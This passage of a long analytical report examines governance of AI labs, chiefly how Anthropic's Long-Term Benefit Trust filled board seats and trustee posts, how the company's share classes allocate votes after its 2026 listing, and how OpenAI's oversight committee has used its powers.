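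On each of these dates, the trust gained the right to fill another seat, but it was not obliged to have a candidate ready. Someone who read the article as a forecast would have expected three trust-elected directors by the end of 2024, when there was only one.

### Four appointments and a departure

The trust elected its first director, Jay Kreps, on 29 May 2024. Kreps co-founded and ran Confluent, a data software company. Luke Muehlhauser left the board at the same time to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, so the board still had four members and an empty fifth seat. Shortly before the appointment, the LessWrong post had asked Anthropic to disclose whether the trust had elected anyone. One commenter was about 75% confident that Anthropic had announced the appointment in response to the criticism, and another bet that the timing was a coincidence or the result of internal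 pressure. Neither had direct evidence. The trust had taken about eight months to fill a seat that it could have filled when Anthropic announced the trust.

Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, joined the board a year later. He had served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). He said he joined because he believed in Anthropic's approach to AI development. That statement gives no reason to expect him to be a sceptic, though a director who believes in a company's approach could still oppose managers who depart from it.

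Anthropic (2026) announced Chris Liddell's appointment on 13 February. Liddell had been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, and White House deputy chief of staff during Donald Trump's first term.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, joined the board on 14 April 2026, and Anthropic announced that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". Anthropic had kept its promise about 17 months before the public deadline, but the trust was slow to act, taking about 17 months to use its right to a majority.

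The majority lasted until 22 May, when Kreps resigned. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

### Which directors belong to the trust

Anthropic's claim of a trust-appointed majority needs checking, because the company never stated who had elected Liddell. The board had seven members in April 2026, so a majority required four. Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan are three of them. The fourth was either Liddell or, as some commenters on LessWrong suspect, Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president.

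Under the commenters' theory, common stockholders originally controlled Amodei's seat, and the trust gained control of it in November 2024 but never replaced her. Kingston first counted Liddell as the trust's fourth director, then decided that Amodei was more likely.

Counting directors doesn't show which reading is right, since the trust has three of six in February and four of seven in April under both. The announcements slightly support the Amodei theory. Shah explained the trust's choice when Hastings and Narasimhan joined, but the announcement about Liddell quotes only Amodei and Liddell.

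Liddell is still the better guess. The September 2026 charter gives common stockholders two seats, and the two Amodeis are the obvious people to hold them. It would also have been misleading for Anthropic to describe a co-founder as appointed by the trust merely because the trust had left her in place. Both theories could be correct at different times, if Daniela Amodei held a trust-controlled seat from November 2024 and moved to a common-stock seat when the board grew. The directors' biographies in the S-1 may settle the question.

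If the commenters are right, the trust had picked only three of the seven directors when Anthropic announced the majority. The trust would also have had the power to remove the company's president from the board, and so more leverage over management than the usual account suggests.

### Seats allowed and seats filled

The table treats Liddell as a trust-elected director and counts a seat as filled only if the trust chose the person in it.

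| Date | Event | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled | Directors in office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | Anthropic announces the trust | 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 29 May 2024 | Kreps joins; Muehlhauser leaves | 1 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| July 2024 | The trust gains a second seat | 2 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| November 2024 | The trust gains a third seat | 3 of 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Late May 2025 | Hastings joins | 3 of 5 | 2 | 5 |
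| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joins | 3 or 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 14 April 2026 | Narasimhan joins | 4 of 7 | 4 | 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 of 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 7 October 2026 | The seat is still empty | 4 of 7 | 3 | 6 |

Multiplying seats by months gives a rough measure of the whole gap. Over the three years from October 2023 to September 2026, the trust could have filled one seat for 9 months, two for 4 months, three for 17 months and four for 6 months, a total of 92 seat-months. The directors it chose served 54 of them, or 59%. Excluding Liddell, they served 46, or 50%. The calculation rounds each appointment and departure to the nearest start of a month and assumes that the trust gained its fourth seat in April 2026.

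The largest part of the shortfall came in the seven months between November 2024 and the end of May 2025. The trust could have chosen three directors during that time, but Kreps was still the only director it had chosen. The rest of the board was two founders and an investor.

Still, the trend over the three years was the opposite of drift. The trust had chosen none of the directors in office in 2023 and half of those in office in October 2026. OpenAI's mission holder started with full control and gave some of it up, so the two labs were moving in opposite directions on this measure, at least until Anthropic's listing changed the share structure.

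### What one empty seat costs

The vacancy in Kreps's seat removed the trust's majority on the seven-seat board. Four trust-elected directors can outvote the other three if they agree. While the seat is empty, a split along the same lines produces a three-to-three tie, which Dario Amodei decides unless he has a conflict of interest in the matter.

Directors may not vote along those lines. They owe their duties to the company, not to whoever elected them, and there is no public evidence that Anthropic's board has ever split this way. The trust's majority would matter most in a serious dispute between the directors it chose and the founders. The empty seat would also have mattered most in such a dispute.

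Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 ten days after Kreps left, and in September it amended its charter in preparation for the listing. With Kreps's seat empty, the remaining six directors oversaw the preparations while the trust was one vote short of a majority. loops, who thought the trust should fill the seat quickly, found it still vacant on 7 October, more than four months after the resignation.

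Only the trust could fill the seat, so it was partly responsible for the loss and could reverse it. A thorough search for a director takes time, and the trust may have wanted to wait for the terms of the listing. But it had elected Narasimhan only two months after Liddell joined, so it could apparently move faster when it had a candidate.

Anthropic's S-1 describes the Class T directors as a majority of the "authorized" members of the board. This is accurate because authorised seats include empty ones. Trust-elected directors did not outnumber the other sitting directors when loops counted them, but a reader who misses the word "authorized" will assume that they do.

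The Reuters report on the S-1, *Who controls powerful AI?*, gives the board roles of Hastings, Narasimhan, Liddell and Daniela Amodei, and names no new director. Financial Express reported none in its article on the amended prospectus of 6 November. Neither article was meant to list the whole board, so this is weak evidence that the seat stayed empty. The last firm count, from October, is three trust-elected directors out of six. It holds for December 2026 only if the trust appointed no one in between, and a new director would restore the trust's majority at four of seven. Anyone using the count for a later date should first check Anthropic's own list of directors.

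### The trustees themselves

The trust has also struggled to fill its own seats. The Anthropic board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and only one of them, Shah, was still serving in October 2026.

| Trustee | Period of service | Background | Reason for leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | From 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | |
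| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Evidence Action, a development charity | End of term |
| Zach Robinson | 2023 to January 2026 | Head of Effective Ventures US, later of the Centre for Effective Altruism | End of term |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 to December 2023 | Head of RAND, a policy research organisation | To avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to April 2024 | AI alignment researcher | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
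| Richard Fontaine | From mid-2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | January 2026 to July or August 2026 | Former justice of California's Supreme Court; head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | From July 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve; economist | |
| Christopher Stubbs | From October 2026 | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | |

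The trust had its full five members for only about the first three months, then fell to three, and has had three or four ever since. When Bernanke joined on 9 July 2026, he was the fourth, and Anthropic planned to add another, according to NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust*. Cuéllar then left, and by late August Kingston counted only three trustees. Stubbs filled one of two vacancies on 21 October, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which cites Fortune. Two weeks later, the amended prospectus still gave five as the intended number of trustees.

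If the trustees decide by majority vote, any two of them could have elected a director during the periods when there were only three. The unpublished trust agreement may set a stricter voting rule or require a quorum, which is another reason to publish it.

When the trust elected its first director, Kreps, Matheny and Christiano had already left and no one had replaced them. The only remaining trustees were Bahl, Robinson and Shah, who had all led charities.

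### Has the trust's expertise moved away from AI safety?

By late 2026 several commentators had concluded that the trust no longer included AI safety specialists. Kingston thought the trust represented foreign policy and economic disruption fairly well but was weaker on alignment and the danger of humans losing control of AI. After reading the S-1, Zvi wrote that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

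The roster supports part of this claim. Christiano was the only founding trustee who had made his career in technical AI safety. A commenter on LessWrong also counted Matheny as an AI safety expert, but Matheny ran an organisation best known for defence and policy research, so he could equally count as an expert in national security. The trust started with one or two safety specialists out of five trustees. In October 2026 it had none, and its four trustees came from global health, national security, economics and physics.

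The idea of a move towards national security, law and economics fits less well. National security was one of the fields Anthropic wanted on the trust from the start. Cuéllar, the only trustee from law, left after little more than half a year. Economics is new, but so is physics. The largest change in numbers was the fall in charity leaders from three to one.

The trust has explained most of its choices. Anthropic reported that Shah valued Fontaine's national security experience because of AI's growing effect on global security. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) quoted Shah as saying that AI was becoming "a defining factor in geopolitical competition" and that the trust needed leaders who understood this. In the same announcement, Anthropic explained the mix of trustees by pointing to AI's implications for global health, international security and society as a whole. Shah praised Bernanke's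 expertise, independence and judgement during the financial crisis, and called that the standard the trust looks for, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke, ex-US Fed Chair, joins Anthropic's AI benefit trust*. The reasons given in the press for choosing Stubbs came from Daniela Amodei, who pointed to his commitment to data, evidence and scientific integrity.

These reasons are all defensible. The trustees' main task is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions under pressure may well do that better than researchers. A trustee can also take catastrophic risk seriously without being a specialist in it. Kingston notes that Bernanke endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. Stubbs belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about the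 problem of AI models giving different answers to the same question.

The loss of safety specialists still matters because none of the four directors counted above came from AI safety. They had run a software company, a streaming service, the finances of large corporations and a drug company. Narasimhan's background is the closest, since drug companies have to prove that a product is safe before they sell it, and Anthropic stressed that he had overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines. But if Anthropic's managers presented a technical argument that a model was safe to release, neither the trustees nor the directors they elected could draw on a career in the field to judge it. They would have to rely on the company's own researchers or hire outside experts.

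OpenAI's mission holder has more expertise in AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation's board includes Zico Kolter and, since September 2026, Christiano himself. Anthropic's S-1 still lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, but the trust had no AI safety specialist on the day of the filing.

### Was the trust too slow?

The critics' strongest evidence is the record of board appointments. The trust took about eight months to elect its first director and another year to elect its second. It had the right to elect a majority of the board for 17 months before it had one. It lost that majority after 38 days and did not restore it for months.

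Anthropic's theory that young companies need simple governance explains why the trust gained board seats in stages, but not why it left them empty once it could fill them. By November 2024 the company had raised enough money to entitle the trust to fill a majority of the seats, under milestones Anthropic itself had chosen for increasing the trust's power.

A better defence is that the trust's right to elect directors has some effect even when unused. The founders knew that the trust could elect more directors at any time, which may have made them more careful. The trustees may also have been content with the existing board and seen no reason to rush. This defence is strongest for the period when Daniela Amodei may have held a trust-controlled seat, since the trustees may have deliberately left her there.

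However, a threat to elect directors only works if the trust can carry it out quickly. In an emergency, a trust with three part-time members and no candidate in mind would need weeks or months to find someone willing to join the board and oppose the company's managers. Meanwhile, the sitting directors would make the decision. The same criticism applies to OpenAI's old board, which had three empty seats in 2023, although the trust's delays have not led to any known harm.

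### How much influence the company has

Anthropic's managers have more influence over the trust than the required consultation gives them, because at least some candidates also meet the managers they would help oversee. Fontaine said that conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the trust's team had convinced him that Anthropic took the challenges of AI seriously.

Anthropic's consultation rights don't let it veto new trustees, though. Other trustees had chosen three of the four trustees serving in October 2026, and only Shah remained from the company's original selection. The trust is also more independent of management than the OpenAI Foundation's board, where Sam Altman has a vote on new members.

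Consultation probably has its greatest effect before anything becomes public. A candidate whom the founders strongly disliked might withdraw or never receive an offer, and outsiders would see only the agreeable people who remained. So the lack of any known disagreement over a trustee could mean that the founders and the trust agree on what makes a good candidate, or that the trust avoids candidates who might cause trouble. Outsiders cannot tell which from the announcements. The trust could give them a first piece of evidence by disclosing, without naming anyone, how often it had appointed someone against the company's advice.

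### A trustee joins the company

Cuéllar's move is the clearest case of a tie between the trust and management. He became a trustee on 21 January 2026 and left in July or August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Liddell and Narasimhan joined the board while he was a trustee. If the trust elected both, Cuéllar helped choose two of the directors who now supervise him and the company's other managers.

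There are good replies to the suspicion this invites. Anthropic said Cuéllar left the trust to join the company, so he did not hold both positions. The trust would select a successor under its normal process, and it has since added Stubbs. There is also no evidence that Cuéllar had the job in mind when he became a trustee, and he was then planning to lead a research centre at Stanford. His background in diplomacy, law and AI policy makes him an obvious candidate for the post.

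The episode still exposes a gap in the trust's design. Trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic while they serve, so that money will not affect their decisions, but the rule doesn't cover what they might earn later. A trustee who hopes for a senior job at Anthropic has a financial interest in the company, since it is worth around a trillion dollars and such a job is likely to come with valuable shares.

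OpenAI had the same problem with Fidji Simo, who went from its board to an executive job in 2025, so the two labs should get the same mark on this test. Neither move changed who could elect or remove directors, so control rights did not shift, but each brought a member of the supervising body into management.

Stock exchanges already have rules for the reverse case, such as Nasdaq's three-year wait for former employees. When Anthropic announced Cuéllar's new job, it did not mention a waiting period for trustees or say when he and the company had begun to discuss the job. A waiting period of a year or two would remove most of the temptation, but it might also deter some candidates, and the trust already has trouble keeping five members.

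## Read the effect of a stock market listing: founder shares, public shares and the power to overrule

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The listing gave its co-founders a majority of the votes on most matters that stockholders decide, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust kept its right to elect most of the board. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked who can say no under this arrangement when safety and profit conflict. The answer depends partly on the share classes and partly on who can overrule or dissolve the trust.

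### Where a prospectus deals with control

Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which describes a company and its shares to possible buyers. The parts about control are short, and the cover of Anthropic's filing lists them. "Description of Capital Stock" summarises what each class may vote on, "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" gives the company's reasons, and "Management" covers the directors and their committees. The binding rules are in the charter, which is an exhibit to the filing.

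The risk factors are often the frankest part of a company's listing documents. In its own, Anthropic warns that buyers of the public shares cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote or a director election "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC's coverage, reports that the interests of the trust and the founders may also differ from those of other stockholders.

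An S-1 can change until the company sets its share price. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes, and the October filing made the plan official. That filing left the price and the number of shares blank and warned that its contents might change, and an amended version followed in early November. After setting the price, a company files a final prospectus under the SEC's Rule 424(b)(4), which is the version to cite for the terms that took effect. Comparing the governance paragraphs of each version word for word takes about an hour and would reveal any late change.

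### Five classes of stock

| Class | Held by | Votes on | Share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and others, including the founders | General matters, one vote per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, 50.1% in total | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
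| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

General matters include the election of every director outside Class T. Three of the five classes carry votes but no economic rights, so a table of who owns Anthropic shows little about who controls it.

Class N stock has received the least attention, though it is relevant to an old concern about investor influence. In 2024 TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* asked whether Anthropic's structure could withstand pressure from Amazon and Google, which had supplied most of its recent funding. Both are probably among the strategic partners that hold Class N stock, in which case they have no say in ordinary votes. The stock generally converts to Class A, which carries votes, when a partner sells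 it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon and Google still have considerable commercial leverage. Zvi puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

### Three votes

Suppose the trust wants to fill an empty seat among its own directors. Only the Class T share carries a vote on this, so the trustees choose the director and can later remove them. Neither public investors nor Founder LLC can vote on either decision.

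Press accounts disagree about how many seats this covers. Bilanz gives four of seven. Head Topics gives three, plus a fourth director whom the trust nominates and a board committee must accept. The S-1's cover gives no number, but says that the Class T directors will be a majority of the authorised board. The charter before the listing had seven seats, and three is not a majority of seven, so the trust elects four directors. Head Topics may still be right that a committee must accept the fourth, in which case the trust would choose only three freely.

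The second vote is for one of the other three seats. Classes A and F vote together, and under Delaware's default rule the candidate with the most votes wins, so Founder LLC's candidate wins even if every other stockholder prefers someone else. The public vote still provides some information, because listed companies must report the results of stockholder votes within four business days. An outsider can subtract the Class F votes to see how much support the founders' candidate had among the other stockholders.

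Under section 251 of the Delaware Code, the board must approve a merger agreement, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must adopt it. With all seven seats full, the trust's four directors can block a merger if they vote together. Founder LLC can adopt or reject any agreement the board approves because its 50.1% is a majority by itself, so the public stockholders can neither force a merger nor stop one.

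While the board seat is empty, the three trust-elected directors could vote against a merger and lose to the other three if the new charter still lets the chief executive break ties. The founders could then complete the merger without the support of anyone the trust had chosen.

A merger can also rewrite a company's charter. Delaware law normally gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that harms its rights, but a merger can harm those rights without triggering that vote. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), preferred stockholders won a separate vote only because their company's charter protected them from changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Anyone checking how safe the trust's powers are should look for similar wording beside the Class T provisions.

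Voting power determines who can block a takeover, and the duties of a public benefit corporation affect whether its directors may refuse one. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that its directors had to accept it, whatever they thought of him as the owner of a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other interests against the price. At Anthropic, the founders could also vote down an offer.

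### How seven people cast one vote

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes rather than a fixed number. This works out at about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote (0.501 ÷ 0.499), so if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F gains slightly more than a billion votes.

Founders of technology companies they still lead usually own shares with perhaps ten votes each, and lose influence as they sell them. Anthropic's founders, however, can sell their Class A shares without losing any Class F votes. An analyst who measured their control by their shareholdings would wrongly conclude that it had declined after a sale.

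The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, whom the prospectus describes as "often referred to as a co-founder", is not a member, according to Protos. Each continuing founder has one vote and a majority decides, so any four of the seven control the share.

Those four would own a small part of the company. The other five founders hold about as many Class A shares as the Amodeis, according to Financial Express. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* valued each founder's stake at about $20 billion shortly after the listing. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters had expected, the seven own about 9% of Anthropic, and any four of them own about 5%. The founders can also vote their Class A shares, so if they all agree, they have a few percentage points more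 than 50.1% of the vote.

Equal votes limit Dario Amodei, who needs three other founders to win a vote, or two if his sister supports him. The Straits Times notes that the seven have stayed united since they left OpenAI. That makes an open split less likely, though they could also disagree in private and then vote together. The S-1's cover says that they will "initially" be the LLC's only members, which suggests that membership can change. The LLC's agreement should say who may join and who decides.

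### After the founders leave

According to the Reuters report that KSL carried, the Class F share disappears once most of the co-founders are no longer involved, and the board then divides into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. The charter should define what counts as leaving and how many founders must leave. Under a loose definition, a founder who gave up daily work but remained an adviser could keep the share in force for years.

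A board of seven would probably split into groups of two, two and three, with one group up for election each year. Nobody could replace a majority in a single election, and by default stockholders would need cause to remove a director. This protects the company from a hostile buyer, but also protects directors who perform badly, which is one reason many large American companies have given up staggered terms.

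Class A holders would gain the most votes from the change, taking over the founders' say on charter amendments, mergers and the seats outside Class T. The trust would keep its four directors, and Zvi expects it to run Anthropic from then on. That is reasonable given the board seats, since no other group could elect as many directors. But public investors could win a general vote without the founders for the first time, and the trust would lose the founders' protection against them.

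### Controlled-company status

Nasdaq treats a company as "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for electing directors. A controlled company may have a board without an independent majority and may put managers on its pay and nominations committees, but it still needs an independent audit committee.

Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust, but uses the exemption only for Daniela Amodei's seat on the nominating committee. Financial Express reports that the company says most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

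Her committee seat adds little to the founders' power over the three directors outside Class T, because Founder LLC already elects them. The seat would matter much more if this were the committee that Head Topics describes, whose consent the trust needs for its fourth director. The two are plausibly the same committee, since the founders have influence on both and this one handles nominations. The charter would settle the question if it names the committee whose consent is required.

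### Who can overrule the trust?

The rule for overruling the trust has appeared in several forms since 2023, and each source describes only part of it.

The 2023 design included the failsafe that Morley and colleagues described, a supermajority vote of stockholders, but Anthropic did not publish the percentages required. AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses AI companies, objected in 2024 that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abrogate the trust. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

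In June 2026, as Anthropic was submitting its draft S-1, Fortune (2026) still described an arrangement that a supermajority of investors could terminate, a power it called a kill switch. According to the paper discussed in the article, Anthropic's structure was nevertheless better than OpenAI's.

Loops found that the September 2026 charter contains no such power, so it was presumably in the unpublished trust agreement. Anyone who read only the charter would have thought the trust much safer than it was.

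Zvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. KSL reports that the filing also allows the Class T stock to cease to exist or pass to someone who is not bound by the mission, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If the stock passed to such a holder, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit, but this is a weak fallback because the balancing duty does little to constrain a board.

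| Version | Who could overrule the trust without its consent | What was uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design of 2023 | A supermajority of stockholders, rising over time | The percentages |
| Charter of September 2026 | Nobody under the charter; presumably stockholders under the trust agreement | The terms of the trust agreement |
| Prospectus of October 2026 | The founders and employees together, on Zvi's reading | The required votes, and what "overrule" covers |

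### Testing Zvi's reading

Delaware's default rules would not give the founders and employees this power. An amendment to the trust's rights needs three approvals. Founder LLC controls only one of them, the general stockholder vote, and the trust could withhold its own approval. If Zvi is right that the founders and employees have this power, the charter or the trust agreement must contain a special provision granting it.

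The share classes fit his reading well. Class E shares give employees votes on a few matters but no money. Anthropic would have had little reason to create such a class unless some decisions needed the employees' consent, and overruling the trust is an obvious candidate. Excluding the co-founders from Class E also makes sense if the employees' vote is meant to be a second approval, because otherwise the founders could cast some of those votes themselves.

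However, the newspaper accounts of the five classes say only that Class E votes on limited matters, and none mentions overruling the trust. Zvi's conclusion is also a single line in a summary of a very long filing, and he does not specify whether "overrule" means removing one director or dissolving the trust.

The reading is probably correct, since he worked through the full filing and the design of the share classes supports it. A careful record would list it as probable and quote the exact clause from the "Description of Capital Stock" section. The threshold matters most, but it also matters whether the employees vote as a separate class, whether the public stockholders have any say, and how much notice the trustees receive.

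The older rule, which let a supermajority of stockholders overrule the trust, may have survived alongside the new one. If it did, and if the count includes the Class F votes, other investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders, because those investors hold only 49.9% of the votes. The founders would also need a third of the Class A votes to reach two-thirds of all votes, or about 70% of the Class A votes to reach 85%. Under these assumptions, the listing protects the trust from investors acting without the founders for as long as the Class F share exists.

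The rest of the structure depends on how hard it is to overrule the trust. If the trust's seats became ordinary ones, Founder LLC would elect all seven directors, and the same 50.1% would be enough to approve any charter amendment those directors proposed. By default, that includes an amendment giving up the company's status as a public benefit corporation.

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI lab xAI, is an example of founder control without a trust. It listed in June 2026, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Weinberg and Pau report that its chief executive, Elon Musk, holds a class of shares with extra votes. A record of this kind should include his exact percentage, which can be found in the ownership table of SpaceX's final prospectus. According to The Straits Times, SpaceX concentrated power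 in one man, while Anthropic's plan spreads it among seven people.

xAI also once had a public mission in its legal form. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which is that state's counterpart to a Delaware public benefit corporation. It had dropped the status by May 2024, and the change attracted little notice until CNBC reported it in August 2025. By then Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission.

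xAI's change was a change in duties, not governance drift as defined here, because Musk directed the company before and after it and no mission holder lost control. The directors lost a legal reason to put the public benefit ahead of profit, and outsiders lost a promise they could hold Musk to. An analyst should record this kind of change separately from drift.

Without the Class T share, Anthropic's structure would be much like SpaceX's, except that four people would have to agree.

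### OpenAI's planned listing

OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had recently submitted a confidential S-1. It had not decided on timing and said "it may be a while", according to AllMind. A few days earlier, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had expected OpenAI's filing to be public before Anthropic set its price. Anthropic listed first, and OpenAI's filing apparently remained confidential, so outsiders have to infer the effects of an OpenAI listing from the existing agreements.

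The OpenAI Foundation's Class N stock (unrelated to Anthropic's Class N) gives it the right to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and a listing would not by itself end that right. The Foundation's 26% stake also gives those directors protection against removal, which a listing would slightly weaken. If OpenAI sold new shares that made up 5% of the company after the sale, the stake would fall to 24.7%.

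OpenAI Group would probably also count as a controlled company, since one body appoints its whole board. But it could not use the exemption as Anthropic does, because its agreements with the attorneys general require every member of the nominating committee to be independent. Sam Altman therefore could not take a seat like Daniela Amodei's at Anthropic.

The greater risk to the Foundation is that OpenAI might renegotiate the terms to make its shares easier to sell. An expert told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement because its structure prevented a reasonable valuation. However, OpenAI's investors paid in full in 2025 even though the nonprofit kept control, and Anthropic has since sold shares with even less voting power to the public. Both facts weaken any claim that a listing requires the Foundation to give up its rights.

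When OpenAI's S-1 becomes public, a reader can first check whether the Class N rights match those in the 2025 charter, and then whether there is any new class with extra votes for managers. A founder class that voted on directors would need the Foundation's approval unless it fell under the exception for some Class B shares.

### A shield for the mission or a way around the trust

Supporters of the Class F share argue that without it, public investors would elect three directors, decide on mergers and amendments, and have reasons to push for profit. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. The company warns buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests.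 Founders who cannot be outvoted can make such a decision and keep control even if the share price falls.

An NDTV opinion column argues that Anthropic's seven founders are unlikely to restrain one another because they share a belief in the company's special role. Former employees had told the columnist that the company's view on existential risk was hard to contradict. The founders also have a great deal to gain from growth. Even if they give away 80% of their wealth, as they have pledged, each would keep about $4 billion at the column's valuation.

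Insulating a founder from investors can also harm the public. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and for years the company resisted shareholder activists who raised concerns about children's safety. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve such concerns, according to The Straits Times. Some investors were asking for more caution than the founder wanted, although supporters of founder control tend to assume that market pressure always makes companies less cautious.

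The two sides mostly worry about different conflicts. Class F protects Anthropic's managers from investors and takes no board seat from the trust. But the trust exists partly to supervise those managers, and protecting them from investors doesn't help it do that. If the founders need only the employees' agreement to overrule the trust, the people it is meant to supervise hold half of the power to end that supervision.

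The employees' half may be easy to get. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. According to TIME, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that weekend that the same could not happen at Anthropic. On Zvi's reading, an alliance of managers and staff like the one that defeated OpenAI's board by threatening to leave could defeat Anthropic's trust with a lawful vote.

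Employees could also refuse. Many people join Anthropic because of its safety mission, and they might protect the trust from founders who had lost interest in it. Investors, who held the equivalent power under the 2023 design, had less reason to protect it. The new rule is therefore better for someone who worries mainly about investors and worse for someone who worries mainly about managers.

The listing moved general voting power from investors to founders, which counts as drift towards founders but takes no power from the mission holder. The power to overrule the trust has probably moved in the same direction, which weakens the trust against the people it supervises. How much it weakens the trust depends on the terms for overruling it. OpenAI's board gave in within five days to pressure that might have faded in a month. Trustees would have time to explain themselves and replace directors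 if overruling them required a very large majority of employees and several months' notice, but almost none if it required only a simple majority and no notice.

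## Check whether control rights are used

The OpenAI Foundation can halt the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can replace most of Anthropic's directors. Neither power protects anyone if its holder learns of a problem too late, cannot check what managers report, or would lose the resulting dispute. OpenAI's old board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. After identifying who holds a power, an outsider should look for signs that the holder can use it and for occasions when it has.

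### Information, staff, time and a credible threat

| What the holder needs | Question to ask | Sign that outsiders could observe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Did the holder hear of the problem before the lab decided what to do? | A dated notice to the holder, earlier than the decision |
| Staff | Can someone who does not work for the lab's managers check their account? | Named staff or outside experts whom the holder hires and can dismiss |
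| Time | Can the holder finish its review before the lab acts? | A launch that waited for an unfinished review |
| A credible threat | Would defying the holder cost managers more than complying? | A costly refusal that the lab obeyed |

A committee's power can fail if it lacks staff, information or time to act. Even with fifty analysts, it can't respond to an incident nobody tells it about, and a full briefing that arrives the day after a launch is too late to affect the decision.

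OpenAI's old board seems to have lacked both information and a credible threat. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* quotes a former director, apparently Tasha McCauley, as saying in video testimony, "We did not have a high degree of confidence that we were informed". David Schizer, a law professor testifying for Elon Musk, was asked to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. According to Piedmont Exedra, he replied that a board cannot accept such conduct. Musk's lawyer still had to prove those facts, and a board can act on Schizer's answer only if it finds out about the conduct.

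### What Zico Kolter told the court

The best evidence that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) uses its powers comes from the trial of Musk's claims against OpenAI, which were not about the committee. Musk, who had contributed $38 million to OpenAI, claimed that Altman and Greg Brockman had stolen a charity to enrich themselves. He sought up to $134 billion in damages and the reversal of the 2025 conversion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. Altman testified that he found the accusation hard to make sense of and that only a for-profit structure could have raised enough money, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury ruled on Musk's claims, so its verdict is not a finding that the SSC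 works.

Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that this had also delayed a model. He reported no pushback from the company.

This is good evidence that the committee is given time, because it means launches have waited for it. It is weaker evidence of a credible threat, because Kolter described requests, which the company may have found easy to grant. A three-month delay to a flagship launch would be a much stronger test than a one-week delay to a minor release.

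The two requests are also undated. The committee has existed since spring 2024, so both could have come before the restructuring of October 2025. In that case they would show that the SSC was active when the nonprofit still managed the whole business, but they wouldn't be evidence about the contract that now gives the committee its approval right. It would also help to know how many models the committee reviewed, since two delays in five reviews would suggest a much stricter committee than two in fifty.

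### What the committee knew in the summer of 2026

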